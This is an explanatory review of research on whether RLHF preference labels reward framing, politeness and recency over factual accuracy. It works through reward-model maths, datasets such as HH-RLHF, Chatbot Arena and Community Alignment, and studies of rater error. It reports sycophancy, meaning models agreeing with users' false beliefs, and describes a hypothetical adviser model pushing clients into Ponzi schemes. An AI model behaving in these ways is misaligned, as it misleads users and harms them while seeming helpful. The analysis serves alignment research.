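# Do Human Preference Labels Reward Recency and Framing over Factual Accuracy?

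## The claim and the data it is about

Companies that build chat models commonly train them on human choices. A person, called a rater, reads two answers to the same question and picks one, and the record of that choice is a preference label. The company collects many thousands of these labels from many raters, then adjusts the model to produce more answers of the kind they picked. A common claim is that these labels depend less on whether an answer is correct than on whether it is polite, agrees with what the user already thinks, or gives extra weight to whatever came last.

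Suppose a user preparing a school talk writes that the Great Wall of China is the only man-made thing visible from the Moon, and asks for an opening line based on that. One response explains that nobody standing on the Moon could see any building on Earth, and offers a different line about the Wall. The other calls the idea a wonderful way to start and writes the line. The first response is more accurate, while the second is warmer, accepts the user's premise, and does what the user wanted.

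When a rater picks the agreeing response, the dataset gains the prompt, the two responses and a label showing which one the rater preferred. It usually doesn't include the rater's reason. The record is the same whether the rater believed the myth, knew better but liked the tone, thought that someone who asks for a line should get that line, or was in a hurry.

A preference label also doesn't mean that the chosen response is good. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online introduction to the subject, points out that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative; both may be wrong. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer one response, but developers commonly reduce that to a win or loss before training. Choosing a slightly nicer answer then counts the same as choosing a correct answer over a dangerous one.

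### From label to model

The training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with prompts from hired workers, ordinary users or the developers. For each prompt, a model writes two responses, sometimes more, and a rater picks one. Lambert notes that developers want the responses to come from the model they are training or a closely related one, because different models write differently. In a longer conversation, the chat usually continues from the chosen response, so an early choice also affects what the rater sees later.

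The developers next use the labels to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, ties those numbers to the labels. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give each response 50%. If the agreeing response about the Great Wall scores 1.4 and the correcting one scores 1.0, the gap is 0.4, and the formula gives the agreeing response 1 / (1 + 0.67), or about 60%. Adding ten to both scores would not change this result, because the formula depends only on the gap.

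Training reverses this calculation by finding the scores that make the labels most probable. If 60 out of 100 raters picked the agreeing response, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(60/40), about 0.41, whatever the raters' reasons were. Accuracy affects the score only to the extent that it affected their choices. Real datasets rarely have a hundred raters per pair, and many have only one, so the reward model has to pool data across prompts and learn which features of the text generally go with being preferred.

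*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that reward models trained only on helpfulness labels were very well calibrated. When the score gap implied a 70% chance that raters would prefer a response, raters preferred it about 70% of the time. This shows that the models predicted raters' preferences well, but not whether the raters were right.

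In the last step the developers train the chat model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as maximising

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the old one, and β sets how hard training pushes towards reward. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Take a starting model that gives the two Great Wall responses equally often, with the gap of 0.41 from above. At β = 1 the trained model agrees with the user 60% of the time, the same split as among the raters. At β = 5 it agrees about 88% of the time. Actual training only approximates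 this solution, but the arithmetic shows why a modest lean in the labels might matter. A developer can also leave the model as it is, draw several responses to each prompt and keep the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-N sampling.

The claim is about labels that come from a person's judgement. Some training doesn't need that judgement. In mathematics, as Lambert describes, developers can build pairs automatically by matching a correct answer with an incorrect one.

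### Three released datasets

Most of the human preference data behind leading models is private. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and the mix of human and AI-made labels behind the latest models is unknown. Research on what raters reward therefore relies on a few public collections, one of them several years old, and its findings may not apply to the data companies use today.

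Three collections recur in this research. Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, released HH-RLHF, where HH stands for "helpful and harmless". *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website, now called Arena, where visitors compare models. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), mostly at Meta, released Community Alignment in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

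| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | US crowdworkers | Visitors to the site | 3,603 paid annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Size | About 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons | About 240,000 votes by January 2024 | 233,319 comparisons |
| Author of the prompt | The rater | The rater | The researchers for some opening prompts, otherwise the rater |
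| Choice | One of two, on a scale of strength | One of two, "tie" or "both are bad" | One of four |
| Standard | More helpful and honest (more harmful, in red-teaming) | None given | The rater's own opinion and values |

The HH-RLHF raters came from two freelance platforms, Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. At one stage, roughly twenty people accounted for about 80% of the data. Mechanical Turk workers, who supplied most of the comparisons, were paid by the task, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this encouraged quicker conversations.

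In the detailed version of their instructions, Bai and colleagues warned raters that the model makes up facts, websites and statistics, asked them to fact-check specific claims, and added: "Be very careful not to reward the AI for telling you something false!" They also said that the AI should always be polite and friendly, so a preference for politeness in these labels partly reflects the instructions. They did not expect much fact-checking, and they report that raters often preferred responses with web links that did not work, though clicking a link would have revealed this. They chose their regular workers for how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, and did not filter them by the quality of their labels. When the researchers later judged a sample themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

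In the red-teaming part of HH-RLHF, raters tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* response. A win there means something close to the opposite of approval, so this part needs to be handled separately.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type any question, read answers from two anonymous models side by side, and vote. The site reveals the models' names afterwards. Chiang and colleagues asked voters only which response was better, because they thought it too difficult to set a consistent rubric for so many different people. Voters are not paid but can use the models for free, and the site's operators expect that most voters are hobbyists and researchers. The site also uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but it scores whole models for a league table, whereas a reward model scores single responses.

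Arena voters don't have to check the claims in the answers they compare. To see what checking would change, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge 160 of the comparisons again, without knowing which model had written which answer. The students looked up claims with tools such as a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the student and the pair of models, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap between these rates to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The students and voters agreed fairly well, but every comparison set GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, against a weaker one, and they would probably agree less often on models closer in quality.

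Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment to record how people's values differ. Raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Their instructions told them to rely solely on their own opinion and to avoid the influence of news articles and other sources of information. This is nearly the reverse of the HH-RLHF guidance on accuracy, and a rater who looked up the Great Wall would arguably be breaking the rules. Three of the four candidate responses on the opening turn, and all four on later turns, came from a model instructed to represent diverse values, so they may differ more in outlook than in correctness. The fourth opening response was an ordinary short answer. The researchers kept health, politics and misinformation out of their pre-written prompts, which removes many of the subjects on which users hold consequential false beliefs, but raters could still raise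 politics or religion in the prompts they wrote themselves.

The quality checks for Community Alignment were stricter than Anthropic's. In some test items, only one of the four responses was relevant to the prompt, and the researchers removed raters who failed two of these items during training. Auditors also read samples of the raters' written explanations. In total, the researchers removed more than 350 people. These checks catch careless raters but would miss a careful rater who prefers a false answer. The explanations, which accompany 44% of the comparisons, are still an advantage over ordinary labels because they give some of the raters' reasons.

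The datasets differ in whether the rater also wrote the prompt, which bears on whether ratings reward agreement with the user. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the responses, since this may encourage flattery. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the same person does both, so if the Great Wall pair came up there, the rater would have just stated the myth. When Community Alignment uses a pre-written prompt, the rater has no personal stake in the claim, at least on the opening turn.

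*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares all three datasets and suggests that their protocols may put raters in different roles. If so, the preference a study measures would depend partly on who the raters were and what instructions they were given, and a result from one dataset would be weak evidence about human preferences in general until it also appeared in another.

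### Four statements in one claim

The claim combines statements that can be true or false separately:

1. Labels favour framing alignment, meaning that a response gains by accepting the beliefs, premises or self-assessment in the user's message.
2. Labels favour politeness.
3. Labels favour recency, or extra weight on what came last, a phrase that fits several quite different effects, from the order in which a rater reads two responses to the place of a remark in a long conversation.
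4. Each of these outweighs factual accuracy.

Evidence for the first three does not establish the fourth, because raters may like agreement but like truth more. Testing the fourth requires conflict pairs, in which the more accurate response is the less attractive one. Even these can mislead. In the Great Wall pair, the inaccurate response is both more agreeable and warmer, so a vote for it does not show which quality persuaded the rater.

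The suspicion behind the claim came before there was much evidence. Ajeya Cotra described a version of it, about powerful future systems, in a 2021 guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog *Cold Takes*. The post compares the person training such a system to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can judge candidates only by what looks good to a child, so the interview may favor a "Sycophant", who does whatever pleases the child in the short term, as much as a candidate who means well. Similarly, human evaluators will sometimes approve of bad work that looks good, and training then strengthens whatever earned the approval. One of Cotra's examples is a financial adviser model that puts its customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns seem excellent.

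Cotra also recorded a reply from optimists that if people reward honest answers wherever they can check them, the model may well learn to answer honestly where they cannot. The argument it answers requires only that evaluators can mistake a good-looking answer for a good one. Neither the argument nor the reply depends on politeness or recency.

Perez and colleagues took up the idea in 2022 with existing language models. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) credit both Cotra and Perez and colleagues with the hypothesis that flaws in human preferences drive sycophancy, which is agreement or praise when the facts warrant correction. They add that the evidence until then came mainly from proof-of-concept tests in which the user states a view and the model agrees. Shapira and colleagues cite Perez and colleagues among studies finding that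 sycophancy increases with model size.

Evidence of that kind is about models, so it supports only an inference about the labels. A model might have picked up agreeableness from its pretraining text, or training might have exaggerated a slight preference for it in the labels. Sharma and colleagues then examined the labels in HH-RLHF directly and found that matching the user's views helps a response win.

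No study found so far tests all four statements on the same labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues come closest in coverage. They graded responses from all three datasets for how far each went along with the user, and recorded whether the user's claim was valid, which addresses the first statement and part of the fourth. They warn that results from earlier studies of sycophancy are difficult to compare directly because the studies used different definitions, settings and judges.

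## What it means for labels to reward one quality more than another

There are several ways to measure how much a quality counts in preference labels, and they can give opposite results for the same labels. For example, a study may find that labels correlate more strongly with agreeableness than with factual accuracy, even when those labels also show that raters prefer a true answer to an agreeable one.

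### Four measures

The most basic measure is how often the two responses in a pair differ in the quality. If the responses in every pair are equally polite, the labels can't show whether raters like politeness.

Correlation summarises the whole dataset, including pairs in which both responses have the quality equally. A researcher codes each pair as +1 if response A has more of the quality, −1 if response B does, and 0 if they are equal. The researcher then codes the label as +1 if the rater chose A and −1 if the rater chose B. The correlation between the two sets of codes measures how closely the raters' choices follow the quality.

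Logistic regression estimates the effect of each quality with the others held equal. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but builds the gap between the two scores out of named differences:

r(A) − r(B) = b₁ × (difference in agreeableness) + b₂ × (difference in accuracy)

The researcher can add terms for length, formatting or any other recorded feature. If the accuracy coefficient b₂ is 1.1, a response that is more accurate than its rival but otherwise equal has odds of e^1.1, or about 3 to 1, of being preferred.

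The win rate in conflict pairs is how often the more accurate response beats the more agreeable one. This measure is closest to the wording of the claim, but conflict pairs may be scarce.

### A worked example

Take an invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, in which the responses can differ in only two ways.

| How the two responses differ | Pairs | What raters chose |
|---|---|---|
| Only in agreeableness | 600 | The agreeable response 360 times, the other 240 |
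| Only in accuracy | 20 | The accurate response 15 times, the other 5 |
| One response is better on both | 22 | The better response 18 times, the other 4 |
| Conflict pairs | 30 | The accurate response 20 times, the agreeable one 10 |
| In neither | 328 | Either |

Agreeableness differs in 600 + 22 + 30 = 652 pairs. The more agreeable response wins 360 + 18 + 10 = 388 of them and loses 264, which is 124 more wins than losses. Accuracy differs in 20 + 22 + 30 = 72 pairs. The more accurate response wins 15 + 18 + 20 = 53 of them and loses 19, which is 34 more wins than losses.

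If the responses appear in random order, the correlation is the surplus divided by the square root of (differing pairs × all pairs):

- agreeableness: 124 / √(652 × 1,000) = 124 / 807 ≈ 0.15
- accuracy: 34 / √(72 × 1,000) = 34 / 268 ≈ 0.13

The labels correlate more with agreeableness, but accuracy raises a response's odds of winning more. When two responses differ only in agreeableness, the more agreeable one wins 360 to 240, or 1.5 to 1. When they differ only in accuracy, the more accurate one wins 15 to 5, or 3 to 1. The regression coefficients, 0.41 and 1.10, are the natural logarithms of these odds, and they also fit the remaining groups. A response that is better on both qualities should win at 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 to 1, or 18 times in 22. In a conflict pair, where one response is more accurate and the other more agreeable, the accurate one should win at 3 / 1.5 = 2 to 1, or 20 times in 30.

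These raters put accuracy first. Their labels correlate more with agreeableness only because the responses differ in agreeableness nine times as often as in accuracy, so a stronger correlation with one quality does not imply that raters reward it over another. The correlation depends on the models that wrote the responses as well as on the raters. If the company switched to a model that made more factual errors, more pairs would differ in accuracy and the correlation with accuracy would probably rise, even if the raters' preferences stayed the same.

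The conflict pairs are the most direct evidence, but there are only thirty. A standard 95% interval for 20 wins in 30 runs from about 49% to 81%, so a researcher with this dataset couldn't quite rule out an even split.

### Rankings that depend on how often responses differ

Regression doesn't always avoid this problem. Researchers often standardise their features, so each coefficient describes the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase instead of the effect of having the quality or not. In the invented data, the standard deviation is 0.81 for agreeableness and 0.27 for accuracy. The standardised coefficients are 0.41 × 0.81 ≈ 0.33 for agreeableness and 1.10 × 0.27 ≈ 0.29 for accuracy, so agreeableness again has the larger effect.

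Some measures give even more weight to common differences. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, rank traits by what they call strength. An AI annotator first says which response in each pair shows more of a trait, or that neither does. The share of pairs in which it picks one is the trait's relevance. The researchers then compute Cohen's kappa, which measures how far the annotator's picks and the human choices agree beyond chance, and multiply:

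strength = kappa × relevance

When the order of the responses is random, kappa is twice the win rate minus one, so strength is wins minus losses, divided by the total number of pairs. In the invented data, strength is 0.124 for agreeableness and 0.034 for accuracy, so it is nearly four times as high for the quality that raters care about less. Findeis and colleagues chose this weighting to pick out traits that matter across much of a dataset.

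They applied it to 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, collected in the summer of 2024. "More factually correct" had the third-highest strength of all the traits they tested, at 0.11, behind more structured formatting (0.17) and greater length (0.16). These scores don't show that Arena voters care more about formatting than about facts, because the same strength can arise in different ways. For a strength of 0.11, the annotator might have seen a difference in correctness in half the pairs, with the more correct response winning 61% of them, or in 15% of the pairs, with the more correct response winning 87%. Voters in the second case would care about correctness far more than voters in the first.

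The overall score of a model that predicts human choices can also hide poor results on conflict pairs. *Style over Substance* (2026) audited automatic judges that predict which of two descriptions of an emotion people prefer. A predictor that used only the length of each description and which model wrote it scored 65.8, almost as high as a trained text judge at 66.5. In pairs where the human label went against the writing models' usual standing, the trained judges followed that standing 63% to 80% of the time, which made them less accurate than random guessing.

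### One choice, several explanations

The two responses in a real pair differ in dozens of ways. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) compares a rater's choice to a student's choice of Brown University over Penn State. People would automatically guess that the student wanted small classes, not a name early in the alphabet. A standard Bradley-Terry reward model lacks the background knowledge behind that guess and treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason for the choice. A correlation between a quality and raters' choices has the same weakness, because it includes the effects of everything that tends to accompany that quality.

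One remedy is to build pairs that differ in only one quality. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer a set of questions, rewrite each answer to add a single feature, and then rewrite the result to remove that feature, so that both versions showed the effects of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 such pairs. For comparison, the researchers examined 2,500 ordinary pairs from a dataset used to train reward models. When only one response in a pair used technical jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. When only one had a structured format, such as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time.

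In the controlled pairs, jargon correlated less with human choices than it did in the training data, and structure correlated substantially more. Jargon's correlation in the training data was probably due in part to other qualities of the responses that contained it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may notice a feature more when little else differs, so controlled pairs could exaggerate how much it influences everyday choices.

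Regression is the other remedy, but it controls only for features that someone has recorded. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to mark each response in HH-RLHF for features such as harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence. It then regressed the scores of a reward model trained on that dataset on those marks. With the prompt and the other features held constant, a harmless response scored 2.09 points more than a harmful one, and an eloquent response scored 0.81 points more than one that wasn't. If eloquent responses also tended to contain more relevant detail, and no feature captured that detail, the regression would attribute its effect to eloquence.

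Agreement with the user is a special case of this problem, because users are often right. Suppose there are 100 pairs in which the user states a belief, one response agrees and the other disagrees. The user is right in 80 of them. The raters don't favor agreement and pick the accurate response 75% of the time. The agreeing response then wins 60 of the 80 pairs in which the user is right and 5 of the 20 in which the user is wrong. Its total of 65 wins in 100 looks like a clear preference for agreement.

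The mistake is visible in the 20 pairs where the user is wrong, because the agreeing response loses three times out of four. Looking at those pairs separately would correct it, and so would a regression that includes accuracy. Sharma and colleagues put many qualities into one regression, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues separate users' valid claims from their invalid ones. Both corrections depend on measuring accuracy well.

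### Noisy measurements of accuracy

To find out which response is more accurate, a researcher needs someone or something to check, and the checker will make mistakes. Suppose an AI judge identifies the more accurate response correctly 80% of the time, while raters still choose the accurate one 75% of the time, as in the worked example. The response that the judge *marks* as accurate then wins

0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65%

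of the time, and the odds drop from 3 to 1 to about 1.9 to 1. If the judge is right only 70% of the time, the win rate is 60% and the odds are 1.5 to 1, exactly the same as for agreeableness. The raters haven't changed, but the researcher would report that accuracy and agreeableness count equally.

False positives make this worse for a rare quality. In the worked example, 928 pairs have no difference in accuracy. If a judge wrongly reports a difference in 5% of them and picks the "more accurate" response at random, it adds about 46 pairs in which that response wins half the time. Even if the judge labels the 72 real differences correctly, the measured win rate falls from 53 in 72 (74%) to 76 in 118 (64%).

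Both calculations assume that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the raters'. If a confident tone misleads both, they will agree because of the tone, and accuracy will seem to matter more than it does. The figure of 0.11 for factual correctness on Chatbot Arena comes from an AI annotator, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it could be too high or too low.

Tone can be hard to measure reliably, even though it requires no fact-checking. Revel and colleagues had two smaller models repeat GPT-4 Turbo's scoring on 1% of the dataset. The models' scores largely agreed for harmlessness and coherence, but those for eloquence and for positive or negative sentiment were in some cases entirely uncorrelated. Noise can therefore shrink the coefficients for style as well as the one for accuracy.

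Yes-or-no marks can also hide real differences between responses. GPT-4 Turbo gave both responses the same marks for helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of the HH-RLHF pairs. Revel and colleagues read some of the pairs and confirmed that the two responses were often hard to tell apart. But because each mark was only a yes or no, two helpful responses got the same mark even if one was much more helpful.

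### Finding features without choosing them first

The studies above mostly test qualities that researchers thought of in advance, so they can miss others. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first derive features from the responses, then test which ones predict the labels.

The method first turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, and subtracts one response's list from the other's. The result describes how the two responses differ, but people can't interpret the numbers directly. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns, without using the preference labels, to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, with only about four active in any one pair. Because so few features are available, each tends to represent a kind of difference that recurs throughout the dataset. A positive value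 means that response A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that response B does.

Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes how the responses differ, for instance "uses emojis". A second model tests the description on 300 other pairs by judging which response fits it better. The researchers keep a feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features per dataset passed.

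The last step is a logistic regression of the labels on each feature. Movva and colleagues report the change in win rate between pairs in which response A has more of the feature and pairs in which B has more. A change of +19 points means that the response with the feature wins roughly 59.5% of the time and the one without it 40.5%. Pairs in which the feature is inactive are excluded, so a rare feature's score isn't pulled toward zero. In the worked example, agreeableness would score about +19 and accuracy about +47. Movva and colleagues control only for length, so one feature's score can still reflect the effect of another, and they say they cannot be sure any feature causes the choices.

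Features that vary between responses are called *measurable* preferences, and those that also predict the label are called *expressed* preferences. Two datasets show why the distinction matters. PRISM, a collection of conversations about contentious subjects, and Community Alignment both told raters to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. Community Alignment's responses mostly came from one model told to express diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or thrift. If PRISM's responses seldom differ in whether they recommend thrift, its labels can reveal little about whether raters prefer it. Developers can check how responses differ before they pay for labels.

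Movva and colleagues ran the method on seven datasets: PRISM, the three collections already described, Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, a safety dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF, and the mixture of preference data used to train the open model Tulu 3.

| Dataset | Described features that predict the label | Largest gain in win rate (points) | Largest loss in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 7 of 22 | Headings, lists and bold text, +19 | Refusing the request, −31 |
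| Community Alignment | 29 of 31 | Direct, practical suggestions, +36 | Prose instead of lists, −48 |
| HH-RLHF | 15 of 24 | Neutral tone without profanity, +14 (level with withholding harmful advice) | Uncertainty or deflection, −14 (level with engaging with violent or illegal requests) |
| PRISM | 13 of 23 | An informative answer of several sentences, +44 | Answering only "yes", −32 |
| Reddit | 12 of 25 | Concise, direct advice, +31 | A brief reply without substance, −12 |
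| PKU-SafeRLHF | 7 of 16 | A long, reflective essay, +10 | Fulfilling a harmful request, −34 |
| Tulu 3 | 15 of 19 | Coherent, fluent language, +43 | A short, minimal response, −34 |

Most of the datasets favoured direct, relevant answers and structured formatting, but they often disagreed about other qualities. A flippant joke helped a response on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF raters preferred a model to refuse unethical requests, while Arena voters penalised refusals more than anything else, often choosing toxic content instead. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 Arena pairs that showed the refusal feature most strongly, the score of a reward model trained on the data rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where guessing scores 25%. Its performance elsewhere did not get worse.

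Raters within one dataset also disagree, so an average effect can describe the majority well and still be wrong about a sizeable minority. In Community Alignment, raters overall prefer lists to prose by a wide margin, but an estimated 18% of them prefer prose.

A feature's description can also mislead. In Community Alignment, responses did 34 points worse when they mentioned environmental sustainability, although three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The pairs suggest that the raters probably disliked the irrelevance more than the environmentalism. Users had asked about outfits for a formal event or how to build a website, and one response gave them unrequested advice about renting clothes or choosing a web host that runs on renewable energy.

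*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) gives a stronger reason for caution about descriptions. It applied a sparse autoencoder to a model's internal activity on 7,008 stories and described the twelve strongest features in words. When an AI judge scored the stories against those descriptions, its scores correlated only weakly with the features, at 0.11 or lower for eleven of them and 0.24 for the other. The corresponding average for Movva and colleagues was higher, at 0.33, but their descriptions still omit much of what the features respond to.

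### Why no feature concerns accuracy

The seven datasets yielded 160 described features, 98 of which predict the label. None of them is about factual accuracy. Perhaps the closest is a Chatbot Arena feature for responses that claim they can generate images when the other response admits that it can't. Responses lost 3 points for making the claim.

The study could hardly have found an accuracy feature, so the lack of one is weak evidence that raters ignore the truth. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because correctness might dominate the labels there. That possibility, which they did not test, is nearly the opposite of what the claim about preference labels would predict. They also think text embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. True and false dates don't differ in the same way as true and false dosages,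 so accuracy probably leaves no recurring pattern in the text for a feature to capture. The autoencoder doesn't see the user's question in the main analysis either.

The method misses some of the information in the labels. Its features achieve 93% of a full reward model's improvement over chance on Chatbot Arena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues suggest that correctness, which depends on the prompt, may explain part of such gaps, but nobody has shown how much.

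Wojtowicz and colleagues also found no accuracy feature in an automated search, but for a different reason. They asked a language model for reasons to choose one chatbot response over another and condensed them into fifteen dimensions, including conciseness, structure, clarity, emotional resonance and formality. These dimensions came from the model's suggestions, not from human choices, and they capture only about 6% of the variation between responses.

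Autoencoders applied to a model's internal activity, instead of finished text, may do better. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) reports that features associated with human preference often reflect factual accuracy, among other virtues. Its closest example to an accuracy feature is one for structured, analytical content about calculation or programming, but wrong calculations would presumably activate that feature too.

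*SparseRM* (2025) provides clearer evidence from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. Of the ten features in the Gemma 2 model that best separated preferred from rejected answers, four concerned whether a statement was correct, including one for "WRONG, untrue remarks". TruthfulQA comes with an answer key, so the preferred answers are the true ones by design. A model can evidently represent correctness in a form an autoencoder can detect, but testing whether raters reward correctness requires human labels and a separate check of the facts.

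## Factual accuracy: how much it counts and whether raters can see it

A rater who picks a response with a factual error either missed the error or saw it and preferred the response anyway. The label is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Raters who miss errors need more time, a search engine or knowledge of the subject. Those who notice errors but tolerate them need different instructions, unless they have a good reason, such as the error being too small to matter.

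Some simple arithmetic shows why a win rate can't separate the two. Suppose raters notice the difference in accuracy in a share d of pairs and then choose the more accurate response with probability p. In the other pairs they go by other qualities, which favour each response equally often. The accurate response then wins

d × p + (1 − d) × 50%

of the time. If it wins 60% of the time, raters may notice every error and mind only a little (d = 100%, p = 60%), or notice one error in five and reject it every time (d = 20%, p = 100%). In conflict pairs the 50% would be lower, because a rater who misses the error goes by qualities that favour the inaccurate response. The accurate response could then lose most of the time even if no rater ever tolerated an error.

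Few studies include the second measurement needed to tell whether raters missed an error or noticed it and tolerated it. That measurement must cover either what raters believed about the facts or how their choices change when errors become harder to spot.

### Ten kinds of error

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark errors and a different group judge overall quality. The 900 texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by models of that year such as Falcon 40B and Cohere's Command. The error rates are out of date because current models make fewer and different mistakes, but few later studies use separate groups for the two judgements.

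The first group answered yes or no to ten questions about each text. They looked for harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, claims to do things a chatbot can't do, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, ignored formatting instructions, irrelevance, factual errors, misrepresentation of information in the request, and self-contradiction. The second group gave each text a score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

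The researchers then predicted the quality scores from the error marks with a Lasso regression, which shrinks small coefficients to exactly zero. Each remaining coefficient is the expected drop in the score when that error is present. Six of the ten kinds of error had an effect. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations lowered it much less. The other four each occurred in fewer than 1% of texts, so the result doesn't mean that raters would accept harmful content.

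The quality raters may have missed the factual errors that the other group found, rather than tolerated them, because nobody had asked them to look for any. The error marks were also less reliable for factual errors than for refusals. On a scale that corrects for chance and has 1 as perfect agreement, crowdworkers agreed at 0.94 about refusals and only 0.64 about factual errors, since checking a fact takes more work than spotting a refusal. Noisy marks lower a regression weight, which probably explains some of the gap between the weights for refusals and factual errors.

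A follow-up experiment gives more direct evidence that crowdworkers miss errors. Hosking and colleagues carefully checked 300 texts for each kind of error themselves, and found more factual errors and misrepresentations than the crowdworkers had marked. The crowdworkers had to answer a question about factual errors, so tolerance of errors can't explain the difference. They missed even more when a text sounded assertive. The researchers acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased, but they probably took more care than a paid crowdworker would.

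### Severe errors and minor ones

In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied an early release of votes from Chatbot Arena, again on models now outdated. They had GPT-4-Turbo rate both responses in just over 5,000 pairs on 29 properties, including the number of minor, moderate and severe errors. They then used a regression to estimate how often a response wins if it does better on one property and equally well on the rest, and ran the same analysis on the choices of 32 language models.

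| Response has fewer | Wins with human voters | Wins with GPT-4-Turbo | Highest among the other 31 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 49% | 50% | 51% |
| Moderate errors | 52% | 58% | 56% |
| Severe errors | 63% | 76% | 65% |

Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than advanced models. The comparison with GPT-4-Turbo is partly circular, because GPT-4-Turbo also marked the errors and its two sets of judgments would tend to agree. The human voters look fairly ordinary next to the other 31 models, none of which exceeded 65% on severe errors. Four of the researchers checked GPT-4-Turbo's work and agreed with 85% of the errors it had reported.

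The results also depended on the user's message. On questions that called for knowledge, voters rewarded a lack of severe errors more than any other property. When the user had expressed a subjective opinion, voters most rewarded support for that opinion, followed by rich information and good formatting. A lack of severe errors was not in the top three. When the message contained a mistake or a bias, voters put relevance first and a lack of severe errors second. Correcting the user's mistake was not in their top three, though GPT-4-Turbo put it first. These last two groups had only about 400 pairs each, so the exact order of the properties in them is uncertain.

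Admitting limits was among the three least rewarded properties in all nine groups of questions that Li and colleagues highlight. This can work against accuracy even if raters never knowingly accept an error. A model that says it doesn't know has stated nothing false, but it hasn't answered the question, and voters may prefer a confident guess that they can't check. The heavy penalty for refusals in the study by Hosking and colleagues fits this explanation.

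### Misconceptions without a search engine

Sharma and colleagues tested raters on conflict pairs and varied how hard the error was to spot. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half of them from TruthfulQA and *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast that debunks health fads. GPT-4 wrote the rest, and one of the researchers checked those. The team sorted all 266 into eight difficulty levels by asking Claude 2 how likely each statement was to be true. The easiest level includes the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest includes the belief that Georgia grows more peaches than any other US state, though California grows the most.

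In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. Crowdworkers chose between a response that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed convincingly. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, without access to the internet or other ways to check facts. The response that agreed had an advantage because the researchers had generated 4,096 versions of it and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

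The raters usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. This suggests that they missed errors more than they tolerated them, because raters who recognised each myth and didn't mind it would have picked the response that agreed with it about as often at every level. The inference isn't conclusive, since the difficulty levels came from a model's beliefs and not from people's, and raters may care less about harder misconceptions even when they recognise them. Sharma and colleagues also warn that some of the "misconceptions" may be true, in which case a vote for the agreeing response would have been correct.

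The raters were not the users who held the false beliefs, so they had no opinion to defend. Sharma and colleagues expected this to make the labels more reliable. In HH-RLHF and on Chatbot Arena, the person who states the belief also judges the responses, so the experiment doesn't show how those people would choose.

Collecting more votes for each pair would only partly help, because majority voting reduces careless mistakes but amplifies common ones. If each rater independently picks the correction 60% of the time, the majority of five raters picks it 68% of the time. If each picks it only 45% of the time because the myth is widespread, the majority picks it 41% of the time.

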